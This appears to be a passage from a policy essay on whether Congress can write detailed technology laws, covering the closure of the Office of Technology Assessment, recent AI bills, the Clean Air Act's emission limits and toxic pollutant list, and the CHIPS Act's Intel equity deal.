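### What the office did, and why it closed

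A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congressional committees requested most of its studies. Staff then assembled a panel of outside scientists, companies and other interested groups, who criticized the drafts but did not control the conclusions. A full study often took more than a year. It usually set out several options and their likely consequences and left the choice to Congress. OTA published about 750 studies. Near the end it had roughly 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year, or more than $45 million in today's prices.

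In 1983 OTA reviewed the research on lie detectors and found that it did not establish their validity for screening employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from using them that way. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act is unusually precise. Where it still allows tests, the statute itself requires each one to last at least 90 minutes and limits each examiner to five completed tests a day. So Congress can write technical detail when it has good advice. But it could take five years over this law because lie detectors barely changed in that time.

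Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they started with Congress's own budget. Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) said its studies often came too late for the bills they concerned, and that other bodies could do the work. Some conservatives had also distrusted the office since its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress stopped funding OTA, which closed in September 1995. But Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it could reopen OTA by appropriating money and appointing a board.

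### Who advises Congress now

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress with about 600 staff, answers members' questions in confidence and explains existing law and research. It can often reply within days, but it rarely does original technical work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is much larger and mainly audits federal programmes. It began writing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019.

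GAO's work on AI, like METR's, has been limited by what developers disclose. In a 2025 assessment of generative AI, GAO found that developers generally do not report how much energy and water their models use. GAO has a legal right to the records of federal agencies but no general right to those of private companies. A revived OTA would also have no general right to company records unless Congress gave it one.

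Efforts to bring OTA back have failed so far. In 2019 the House included $6 million for it in a spending bill, but the final law left the money out. The National Academy of Public Administration, which had studied the question at Congress's request, advised strengthening GAO and CRS instead. In November 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for re-establishing OTA (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*) during his unsuccessful run for Senate majority leader.

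Congress has also considered cutting the advisers it still has. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting GAO's funding by half and the Library of Congress's by 10 percent. Marci Harris, a former congressional staffer, objected in The Hill's *A year after Loper Bright, Congress has failed to step up* (2025) that the cuts would eliminate over 1,000 expert positions just after the Supreme Court had given Congress more reason to write laws precisely. Congress kept GAO's funding about level in the spending law it passed in November 2025.

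### Knowledge, time and incentive

Members of Congress may leave details to an agency because they lack the knowledge to write them, the time to pass them, or any incentive to try. More experts would help with knowledge and perhaps a little with time, but not with incentives.

Some evidence suggests that Congress lacks knowledge. *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* (Amon, 2024) cites a survey in which fewer than a third of congressional staff were satisfied with their access to good nonpartisan expertise. Only 7 percent of senior staff were fully satisfied with the time and resources Congress has for understanding policy. Congress has also cut its policy and committee staff over the years while hiring more people for communications and constituent services.

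Most of the agencies' more than two million employees deliver services and never write a rule, so comparing that total with Congress's few thousand staffers, as defenders of delegation often do, exaggerates the gap. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a legal group that opposes broad agency power, examined the statutes behind major regulations from two separate years and concluded that Congress can write detailed instructions and often has. This is good evidence that Congress can find the knowledge it needs for a detailed law, but such a law may still go out of date before Congress returns to it.

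Congress's shortage of time is easier to see. *Congressional Incentives and the Administrative State* (Menashi and Epstein, 2024) reports that Congress has passed all its spending bills on time only four times in five decades. Much other legislation now passes as part of enormous year-end packages. The one for 2023 had over 900 pages of measures unrelated to regular spending, including a ban on TikTok on government devices and a six-year delay of new rules to protect a species of whale. These provisions are quite specific, so Congress was able to legislate in detail, but only in a bill it had to pass anyway.

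Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Schmitt, who wants Congress to write far more detailed laws, doubted that his larger reforms could get 60 votes even with his party controlling both chambers. A better-informed Congress would still need those votes every time it wanted to change a threshold written into law.

### Why members prefer to delegate

Steven Menashi, a federal appeals judge, and Daniel Epstein, a law professor, think incentives matter most. A member who votes for a broad clean air law can take credit for clean air and later blame the agency that imposes the costs. Members can also ask agencies to spend discretionary money in their districts, so they don't have to trade votes with colleagues.

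Voters do little to correct this. Menashi and Epstein rely on a study by the political scientist Ju Yeon Park, who found that voters reward members for speeches at hearings, but that success at passing laws has no effect on their share of the vote. Organized donors do reward effective lawmaking, so members have reason to write laws with donors rather than voters in mind.

Congress has also organized itself around delegation. A 1946 law matched its committees to the agencies and required the committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over how agencies carry out laws. Menashi and Epstein conclude that Congress should concentrate on this oversight, which it is built for and which gets public attention. They doubt that more expert staff would lead Congress to write detailed laws again, because they think permanent experts bargaining with interest groups would reproduce the administrative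 state inside Congress.

That last worry seems overstated for a body like OTA, which analyzed options and did not negotiate bills. Their account also does not easily explain the detailed statutes that the Pacific Legal Foundation found. Members' incentives probably vary with the subject, and a member has more reason to write the details when an organized group wants a particular result. AI developers are among the groups best placed to ask for particular results in AI legislation.

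### Do stricter courts produce more specific laws?

If members of Congress delegate to avoid blame, courts might stop them by striking down statutes that give away too much power. Walters and Ash call this the "Field of Dreams Theory": legislators will legislate if judges enforce limits on delegation. Their paper *If We Build It, Will They Legislate?* (2023) tests the theory on the American states, whose courts have enforced such limits more actively than the U.S. Supreme Court has.

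Daniel Walters and Elliott Ash compiled datasets of all the laws passed by state legislatures and all the nondelegation decisions of state supreme courts. Their several measures of delegation covered both open grants of power and vague language that implicitly leaves decisions to others. They compared how a state's laws changed after its court enforced the nondelegation doctrine with what happened in states without such a ruling. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between states and for trends that affect all of them.

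On some measures, legislatures delegated less after a ruling, but the effect was small. The court decisions explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in delegation, roughly as much as several other factors. Walters and Ash also found some evidence that enforcement led to vaguer language, which legislators sometimes seem to have used when they could not openly hand a decision to an agency.

Congress may respond differently from state legislatures, many of which meet for only part of the year and have small staffs. Still, the result suggests that a stricter rule meant to return decisions about AI to Congress could send some of them to the courts, because under *Loper Bright* judges interpret vague words in statutes for themselves.

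Judges may also apply a stricter test much as they applied the old one. In a related study, whose abstract appeared on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Walters compared states that use the stricter test favored by Justice Gorsuch with states that require only an intelligible principle. Courts in the states with the stricter test were no more likely to strike down statutes.

A 2021 dispute over evictions is a federal example. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had temporarily banned many evictions under an old public health law. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in June that extending the ban past July would require clear and specific authorization from Congress. Congressional leaders failed to agree on a bill and asked the White House to extend the ban under existing law. It did, and the Supreme Court struck the extension down. Congress knew what it had to authorize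 but passed nothing, which suggests that it lacked agreement and incentive more than expertise.

### The record on AI in 2025 and 2026

AI has been a hard test of Congress's technical expertise. Members of the 2023–2024 Congress had introduced close to 100 AI bills by July 2024 and passed none, according to Amon. Bullis (2026) reported in September, in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, that members had again introduced dozens in the 2025–2026 Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

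Very few of the bills became law. Legisletter's *AI Regulation*, a page that tracks them, counts one enacted and another passed by the Senate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It gives online platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. Congress could set that deadline itself because it does not depend on what the next AI model can do. Counts of bills miss some legislation because Congress also puts AI provisions into the annual defense act.

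Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks on a Senate AI safety bill had stalled by late September. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

Democrats then won both chambers and began to argue about how the Senate should handle AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). A chamber sets up a select committee to deal with a particular subject, usually alongside its permanent committees. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer, the two candidates for majority leader, asking for a select committee with enough power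 and resources to help the Senate keep pace with AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

Van Hollen, who complained that the Senate "moves like a glacier", replied by proposing a joint House-Senate committee, arguing that AI touches every permanent committee in the Senate. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also backed a joint committee. Schumer's spokesperson said Schumer had been working with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January. Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Van Hollen as majority leader in early December, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

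A select committee could gather technical staff in one place and spare witnesses from explaining the same model to six panels. Whether it saved time would depend on its powers. If it could only hold hearings, every bill would still go through the permanent committees, whose chairs have little reason to give up jurisdiction. Hickenlooper's letter also supports Menashi and Epstein's view of what members want from hearings. He promises a "constant spotlight" on AI that would position Democrats as the party Americans trust.

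Besides attracting publicity, public hearings let voters see whose advice senators take. Private briefings can teach senators about AI, but without that transparency. In 2023 Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors, and *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls this a consequential mistake. Voters may now care more about such secrecy. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

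### Could AI write the details?

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and computer security expert Bruce Schneier expect AI to help legislatures take power back from agencies. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Lawfare, January 2025), they argued that legislators already want longer and more intricate statutes than their staff can easily produce. *Loper Bright* gives legislators another reason to be specific. If AI drafts the details, Congress can settle more questions itself instead of leaving them to the executive branch.

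Legislatures are adopting AI tools. In September 2025 the House announced that it would offer Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to as many as 6,000 staff members. The United Arab Emirates went further that year and created an office to draft and revise laws with AI, which it expected to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. But its rulers do not need to win over an opposition party, whereas in Congress drafting is only a small part of the delay, and better drafts would not have settled the dispute over evictions.

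AI can help more with gaps in knowledge. A staffer with no scientific training can now get a competent explanation of a proposed test in minutes and ask how a clause would interact with existing law. But the staffer still won't learn what a developer has kept secret. Lobbyists can also use the same tools to write narrow exceptions that are hard to spot in a long bill, a danger Sanders and Schneier have described.

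Agencies have AI tools too, which is the main weakness in the prediction that power will move to Congress. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and wanted a rule ready for White House review in 30 days. If the test questions in an AI statute leaked, Congress could have AI write new ones in an afternoon but would still have to pass a law to adopt them. An agency with the power to revise the questions could publish new ones that week.

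## The Clean Air Act: technical limits written into the statute

The 1988 lie detector law dealt with a machine that barely changed. Congress had tried something harder in the 1970 Clean Air Act, which set limits on car exhaust that no car on the market could meet. The act also told the EPA to control toxic pollutants from factories but let the agency decide which ones. In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself.

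### Ninety percent by 1975

Until 1970, federal limits on car exhaust followed what carmakers could already achieve, so companies had little reason to do better. By the late 1950s, the engineer Eugene Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, carmakers took it seriously only after the 1970 act. The Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls.

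Congress's *Public Law 91-604* (1970) required 1975 models to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Nitrogen oxides had to fall 90 percent below the levels measured in 1971 cars by the 1976 model year. Congress set the percentages and dates but left the EPA to measure the 1971 cars, define which vehicles the standards covered, and design the test. The EPA had 180 days to issue the standards and did so in June 1971, just before the deadline.

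Manufacturers could ask for a single one-year suspension. To grant it, the EPA had to find that the delay was essential to the public interest, that the company had tried in good faith to meet the standards, and that the technology was not available. Congress had also asked the National Academy of Sciences for a separate study, and the EPA could not grant the suspension if the Academy's evidence indicated that the technology was available.

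Henry Ford II warned that the timetable would force the "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", according to Time's *Two Key Decisions*. Five manufacturers applied for the extra year in 1972. Judge Leventhal (1973) wrote in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* that only one of the 500 test cars in the EPA's evidence met the limits, and that no car had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the limits had to hold. Companies had used different test procedures and often did not explain what they had adjusted. The EPA corrected the figures for leaded fuel, wear and the gap between prototypes and production cars, then refused the extra year.

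The court was not persuaded that this method of prediction was reliable, and sent the decision back. In April 1973 the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, granted the one-year suspension and set interim limits. He noted in the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) that his only authority over the statutory limits was to suspend them for one year.

So the agency needed engineers even when Congress set the number itself. Vinsel adds in *Establishing the State of the Art* that the settlement of the 1969 lawsuit barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, which left an "information vacuum". To fill it, the EPA spent 1972 to 1975 assessing the technology and holding hearings.

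More delays followed. Congress added a year in 1974. The EPA postponed the limits again in March 1975 out of concern about sulfuric acid from the new converters, a side effect the 1970 act had not anticipated. President Gerald Ford then asked Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981, and in 1977 Congress gave the industry much of what it wanted. The EPA chronology *Milestones* gives the original and final terms:

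| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Limit after 1977 | Model year after 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 | 1981 |

New cars first met the full set of amended limits in 1981, using converters controlled by on-board computers. They so met two of the three original targets five or six years late. The limit on nitrogen oxides did not drop below one gram per mile until the 1994 models.

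Catalytic converters arrived much earlier than the table suggests, because the interim limits were already strict enough to require them in many cars. General Motors called converters out of the question in 1973 and then put them in 85 percent of its cars, according to a *Science* article of March 1975 reprinted in the Congressional Record. Lead quickly ruins a converter, so drivers also needed unleaded gasoline. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts how the EPA addressed that need in a 1974 rule, using another power in the same act.

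New cars are 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026). Part of that gain came from limits the EPA set later by regulation. In 1999, for instance, it put sport utility vehicles under the same limits as cars, after annual light truck sales had risen from 2.2 million to 8.2 million in two decades.

### Seven standards in twenty years

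The 1970 act set deadlines for regulating hazardous air pollutants but did not name the pollutants. The EPA had 90 days to publish a first list. After listing a pollutant, the agency had 180 days to propose a limit and another 180 to make it final. The limit had to provide "an ample margin of safety" for public health.

By 1990 the EPA had listed eight pollutants, including asbestos, mercury and benzene, and had finished standards for seven, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026).

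John Graham's 1985 article *The Failure of Agency-Forcing* blames the statute more than the officials. The deadlines began only when the EPA listed a pollutant, and listing committed the agency to a very strict limit without clear permission to consider the cost. The EPA held that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so the required "ample margin of safety", read literally, could mean banning all emissions and closing factories. Officials therefore kept asking for better science before they listed anything. The 37 "priority" pollutants they had under study caused between several hundred and several thousand cancers a year, by various estimates.

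*Carcinogens in Air* (Miller, Walker and Wegman, 1985) attributes the trouble to the EPA's own methods. The agency had borrowed its methods for judging cancer hazards from its water and pesticide programmes and combined them with air pollution models built separately, which gave unreasonable results. Both explanations could be true. Either way, an official who listed a chemical was committing the EPA to a limit it might be unable to defend.

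Congress tried a smaller remedy in 1977. It named cadmium, arsenic, radioactive pollutants and a group of organic compounds, and gave the EPA one or two years to decide whether each endangered public health. By 1990, arsenic and radioactive pollutants were on the list, but cadmium was not.

In 1990 Congress wrote the list of hazardous air pollutants itself. It also changed what the EPA had to prove, which probably mattered as much. The EPA would now set limits for one type of plant at a time, based on what the cleanest plants already achieved, instead of starting with a safe level for each chemical. In an industry with more than 30 existing plants, large emitters had to match at least the average of the best 12 percent. New plants had to match the best one. The EPA could consider cost only in deciding whether to require deeper cuts. Eight years after setting the limits, it would check whether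 the remaining health risk was acceptable. It would also review the technology at least every eight years.

The deadlines no longer depended on the EPA's decision to list something. Standards were due for 40 types of source within two years, for half of all types within seven, and for the rest by November 2000. If the EPA ran more than 18 months late, individual plants had to apply for their own limits, usually from state officials. This burdened companies as well as regulators, so companies also had a reason to want the federal standard finished.

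The EPA was still late, and issued the last of the main standards in 2004. But its standards now cover well over 100 types of source, including refineries, chemical plants and steel mills. In the two decades before Congress wrote the list, the EPA had set standards for only seven pollutants. These counts don't measure how much illness the standards prevented, but they do show that the list got the EPA to issue standards much faster.

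### One addition in 31 years

Congress let the EPA add chemicals to the list and let anyone petition for an addition. The first addition was 1-bromopropane, a solvent that probably causes cancer. Dry cleaners and other businesses had used it as a substitute for chemicals already on the list, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Expands the List of Clean Air Act Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2022). A fixed list can thus lead companies to switch to chemicals it leaves out.

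The petitions came from New York State's environment department and a trade group for the makers of competing solvents. The law gives the EPA 18 months to answer a petition. The agency granted these in 2020, describing the request in its announcement as a decade old (EPA 2020). Environmental groups sued that year to make it add the chemical, and the EPA issued the final rule in December 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Suspected Carcinogen First Add to EPA Air Toxics List Since '90* (2022) reported that the agency was then still working on separate rules to deal with the consequences of adding a chemical.

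The EPA has removed four entries over the same period. Two of them belonged to a chemical group that remains listed, so removing them did not lower the official count, which is 188.

After 1990 the EPA worked through the chemicals Congress had named, because each type of source that emitted them had a deadline. For new chemicals, it was again up to the agency to start the process, and the old delay returned. The 18-month deadline for petitions did little by itself. A statutory deadline usually works because someone can sue and ask a judge to order the agency to act, but suing takes money and patience. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 would repeal the Clean Air Act's provision for such citizen suits.

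Listing a pollutant also does not determine how strictly the EPA will regulate it. Mercury stayed on the list while the EPA changed its limits twice. In 2024 the agency tightened limits on mercury and other toxic metals from some coal-fired power plants. It repealed those changes in February 2026, although it predicted in its own analysis that mercury emissions would be higher as a result. The Senate declined to take up a resolution against the repeal.

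### Whether the approach worked

The history of delays supports critics of the car limits. White (1973), in *The auto pollution muddle*, reported that all parties condemned the first suspension of these limits. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* looked back on the 1970 act as a whole and listed missed standards, postponed deadlines and enforcement delayed by court disputes.

Historians of technology tend to judge the law more favorably. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) compares patents with the car emission standards enacted between 1970 and 1998 and finds that both carmakers and their suppliers responded with more advanced controls. Ann Johnson, writing for Equitable Growth (2016), credits the law for requiring a result and leaving companies to find the technology to achieve it. She argues that innovation then gained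 its own momentum.

The favourable view is more convincing for cars. Carmakers had resisted converters for a decade but installed them within five years of the act, and the limit was still worth having even though it did not arrive until 1981. It helped that at least two companies could comply early. Ralph Nader, in *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, pointed to EPA tests in which Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, met the 1975 limits while the big American companies were calling them impossible.

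Graham's criticism of how the 1970 law handled toxic pollutants was largely right. He wanted clearer and faster listing, realistic deadlines and permission to weigh costs and benefits. The 1990 law made some progress on each, but Congress fixed the listing problem by writing the first list itself, while Graham had hoped to make the agency better at choosing. His criticism also applies to what has happened to the list since, because the EPA still finds it easier to leave a chemical off than to add it.

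Carlson and Burtraw, in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act*, argue that policy must be both durable enough to outlast the coalition that passed it and adaptable to new information. The car limits had both qualities, partly because the EPA could tighten them by regulation. The list of toxic pollutants has been durable but much less adaptable.

### Cars, chemicals and AI models

Cars changed slowly enough that the limits were still useful after the delays. Manufacturers needed about two years to prepare their factories for a new model, and 0.41 grams per mile was as good a standard for a clean car in 1981 as in 1971. A limit on what AI models can do would become outdated sooner. If METR's trend continued, models' time horizons would increase tenfold several times during a delay like the one Congress gave the carmakers.

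Chemicals are even more stable. Benzene is as toxic now as it was in 1990, so an old list of toxic pollutants is incomplete but rarely wrong. An old list of dangerous AI capabilities might also stay usable if Congress left the tests for them to an agency, as it did even for car emissions.

Measurement is a bigger difference between car emissions and AI. A gram of carbon monoxide is the same in every laboratory, but the EPA still struggled to compare 500 cars. Companies can also cheat on a good test. In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to run cleanly only during tests. Congress could copy the form of the 1970 law and require AI developers to cut successful attacks on a model's safeguards by 90 percent. But somebody would first have to decide which attacks to include, how skilled the attackers should be and what counts as success, and a developer could lower its score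 without making the model much safer. The computation used in training is easier to measure, and several AI bills use it as a threshold, but like an engine's size, it does not directly measure harm.

Congress also knew roughly what technology its limits would require in 1970. A crude catalytic converter existed, and the remaining work was to make it cheap and durable. AI developers have no comparable device that would make a powerful model reliably safe, so a strict limit with a deadline might lead to repeated suspensions or a halt to new models.

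The 1990 law is a more useful model for AI. Congress could name the first dangers and start the deadlines in the statute itself. It could also set a consequence for agency inaction, such as adding a danger to the list automatically if the agency does not answer a petition within six months. Such a rule would need some protection against companies that file petitions to burden their rivals, as makers of competing solvents had an interest in doing.

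Congress will probably correct limits that are too strict more reliably than limits that are too weak. It amended the car limits twice in seven years because they threatened to stop production at some of the country's largest employers. Its only change to the toxic list was to remove hydrogen sulfide in 1991, and a bill now before the House would restore it. If an AI statute sets a limit too strictly, developers will ask Congress for relief within weeks, but if a limit has become too weak to cover a dangerous model, no one may notice until the model causes harm.

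## The CHIPS and Science Act: Congress directs technology investment

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered companies money to build computer chip factories in the United States, whereas the Clean Air Act limited what companies could emit. Congress therefore had to control the officials who handed out the money as well as the companies that took it. Two presidents with opposite views of the subsidies have since run the programme.

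The American share of the world's chip manufacturing capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Taiwan and South Korea gained much of the new capacity. Some members of Congress worried about weapons that depended on imported chips, and pandemic chip shortages persuaded others.

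### What Congress fixed

Congress created the subsidy programme in a defense act in January 2021 but gave it no money until August 2022. The 2022 Act appropriated $52.7 billion, according to The Washington Times' *CHIPS Act*. It provided $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. Congress set how much of the factory money the Commerce Department would receive each year through fiscal 2026, and let the department use up to $6 billion for loans and loan guarantees. Funding the programme several years in advance reassured companies, but Congress gave up much of the control it has through annual appropriations.

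Congress added a tax credit worth 25 percent of the cost of building and equipping a chip factory, and raised it to 35 percent in 2025. A project qualifies only if construction begins before December 31, 2026. A company that meets the conditions claims the credit on its tax return, so no official chooses the recipients and the Commerce Department has no terms to negotiate.

The U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* sets many more conditions for grants. An applicant needs an offer of support from another government, usually a state or city, and a plan to keep the factory running without more federal aid. It must also commit to training workers. No project may receive more than $3 billion unless the President certifies to Congress that national security requires it. President Biden delegated that certification to his budget director in 2024. Recipients may not spend the money abroad or, according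 to Orrick's *CHIPS Act What Companies Need to Know* (2022), use it to buy back their own shares.

Congress also tried to make sure the factories got built. The Secretary of Commerce must set dates for each project to start and finish, and must recover up to the whole award if the company misses them. The Secretary may waive recovery only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay, and must tell Congress within 15 days.

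### Ten years, 28 nanometres and 5 percent

A company that accepts a grant must agree not to materially expand its chip manufacturing in China, or in any other "foreign country of concern", for ten years. If it breaks the agreement and does not correct the violation, it normally has to repay the full grant. It also has to repay if it knowingly does joint research with certain foreign organizations on technology that raises security concerns.

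Congress made exceptions for older "legacy" chips. Companies may keep running existing plants that make them, and may build new plants that mainly serve the local market. For logic chips, which process data, Congress defined "legacy" as the 28-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2011, or older.

In September 2023, Commerce set the percentages in a final rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the department that ran the programme, published it. An expansion is "material" if it adds more than 5 percent to capacity, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST CHIPS Program Office Finalizes Material Expansion Scope* explains. An existing legacy plant, however, may add production lines as long as its capacity grows by less than 10 percent. A new legacy plant counts as serving the local market if at least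 85 percent of its output goes into products used there.

The first version of the rule left some doubt about whether the limits covered entirely new factories. Commerce settled this three months later, in December 2023, with an amendment, NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*. If Congress had written the faulty definition, correcting it would have required another act.

Congress made such changes easy by exempting the Secretary's work on the China limits from the Administrative Procedure Act's notice-and-comment requirements and judicial review provisions, though Commerce asked for comments anyway.

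Congress wrote the 28-nanometre line into the statute, but at least every two years the Secretary must take comments and consider adding newer technologies to the legacy category. This solves part of the problem with fixed numbers that Winter and Bullock saw in California's SB 1047. However, each addition loosens the limits on China, and to tighten them the Secretary has to find that a particular chip is critical to national security. A line that moves mostly in one direction suits chips, because advanced chips eventually become legacy chips. A compute threshold for AI might have to move down as well as up, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation.

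### What Congress left to Commerce

Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to favour projects that would fill gaps in the domestic chip supply, but it did not name the companies to be funded. It also told the Secretary to "determine the appropriate amount and funding type" for each award. *Additional authorities*, a section of the U.S. Code, also lets the Secretary use contracts, grants and "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement, on whatever terms the Secretary considers appropriate.

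Commerce used that freedom in February 2023, when it invited applications and included two conditions that Congress had not written into the statute. Companies that received more than $150 million had to promise the government a share of any returns above their projections (Harrell, 2025, *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*). Companies that sought that much also had to explain how they would provide child care for their workers.

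Spending money well can take years, even when Congress has provided all of it. Before making an award, Commerce signed a preliminary agreement with each promising applicant, examined its finances and plans, and negotiated a final contract. It announced the first final contract in September 2024, 25 months after the Act. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that is the world's largest contract chipmaker, delayed its second Arizona factory and gave uncertainty about its award as one reason.

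By the end of January 2025, Commerce had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects. About 59 percent of that money was for the most advanced logic chips. Commerce would pay each company as it reached milestones in its contract. Another 12 companies had only preliminary agreements when President Trump took office, and public records showed no final award for any of them by June 2026.

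### A new president and the same statute

In March 2025 Trump told Congress it should get rid of the Act. Congress kept it and increased the tax credit a few months later. The administration turned to renegotiating the contracts. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, told senators in June that a federal contribution of 4 percent or less of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". TSMC and the memory chip company Micron brought the federal share of their projects below that figure by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million. The Congressional Research Service found no company award that Commerce had publicly cancelled or reduced by July 2026. Signed contracts seem to have protected most recipients.

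Intel was in a weaker position. It had an award of about $7.9 billion for factories in four states, but it had lost $19 billion in 2024 and was slowing construction in Ohio. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. On August 22 Intel agreed to give the government 9.9 percent of its shares.

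According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, the government would receive 274,583,000 shares at $20.74 each, or $5.695 billion, for paying out the rest of the factory grant. It would receive another 158,740,000 shares at $20 each, or about $3.175 billion, as it paid Intel under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The total was 433,323,000 shares for $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 each. The government also got the right to buy about 5 percent more of the company at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business fell below 51 percent.

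The government promised to vote its shares as Intel's board recommended on most matters, so it had little formal control despite its very large stake. Intel has other reasons to listen to the government, however, because the government also regulates it.

Five days later the two sides amended the original grant contract. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), says they removed the project milestones, the government's share of high returns, and the workforce requirements "except as required by law". Intel kept its obligations on expansion in China, research with certain foreign organizations and buybacks, and most of the surviving terms came from Congress. Many of the removed terms had come from Commerce. The important exception is the construction schedule, because Congress had required start and finish dates for each project.

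### Was the conversion legal?

Lawyers disagree about whether Congress authorized any of this. Peter Harrell, a former White House official, thinks the deal "likely" complies with the letter of the law but appears to violate its spirit. No clause forbids the Commerce Department to accept shares, and Congress gave it wide power over the type and terms of its awards. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* reports that the department claims its discretion over paying a grant includes the power to ask for equity in return. Biden's profit-sharing condition supports this argument a little, because it also gave the government a financial return that Congress did not mention.

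In 2022, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment that would have required companies to hand over equity or warrants. Critics point out that the Senate did not adopt it, but this is weak evidence of a prohibition, because senators can decline to require something without forbidding it.

A better argument is that Congress did allow equity stakes in other statutes. In 2018 it authorized the Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, to buy minority stakes in companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground* counts only a handful of agencies with such powers, and the Commerce Department is not among them. The Supreme Court made a similar comparison with other statutes in its February 2026 tariff case. Harrell had already suggested that challengers might also invoke the major questions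 doctrine.

Dorf on Law's *Are Government Stakes in Private Enterprises the New Tariffs?* (2025) objects that Congress never cancelled the chip subsidies, and that money belongs to the recipient once the government has granted it. This is persuasive for the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, but Intel gave the government shares in exchange for later instalments, much of which depended on work Intel had not yet finished.

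Dropping the milestones looks harder to defend than taking the shares. Congress provided the money "to incentivize investment in facilities and equipment", and it required the Secretary to set completion dates and recover money when companies miss them. Intel received the rest of its factory grant early, without having to meet the old schedule. The government would probably answer that Intel had already certified at least $7.865 billion of eligible spending on its projects. The two sides also cancelled Intel's obligations only "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law", so a court could find that the duty to recover money for delays still exists. But Lutnick's department would have to enforce that duty against a company the government partly owns.

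### The shareholder's lawsuit

Harrell predicted that the government's best protection would be that few people would be willing to sue. Intel had agreed to the deal and was unlikely to challenge it. He mentioned shareholders as a possible exception, and in March 2026 Intel shareholder Richard Paisner sued the board and the Commerce Department in Delaware.

Paisner (2026) argues in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* that no law lets the government acquire stock in Intel, and that Intel got nothing meaningful in return because the government already owed it the money. He wants the court to cancel the shares. The claim that Intel got nothing meaningful is probably overstated. By late June 2025 Intel had asked for $850 million that it had earned but not yet received, so about $4.8 billion of the factory money was still unclaimed. Getting that sum immediately, without having to meet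 milestones, was worth something. But Trump has helped Paisner's case by boasting that he paid "zero" for Intel.

The government moved the case to federal court on April 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes documents that became public in November, including Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes record that directors found the proposed terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants.

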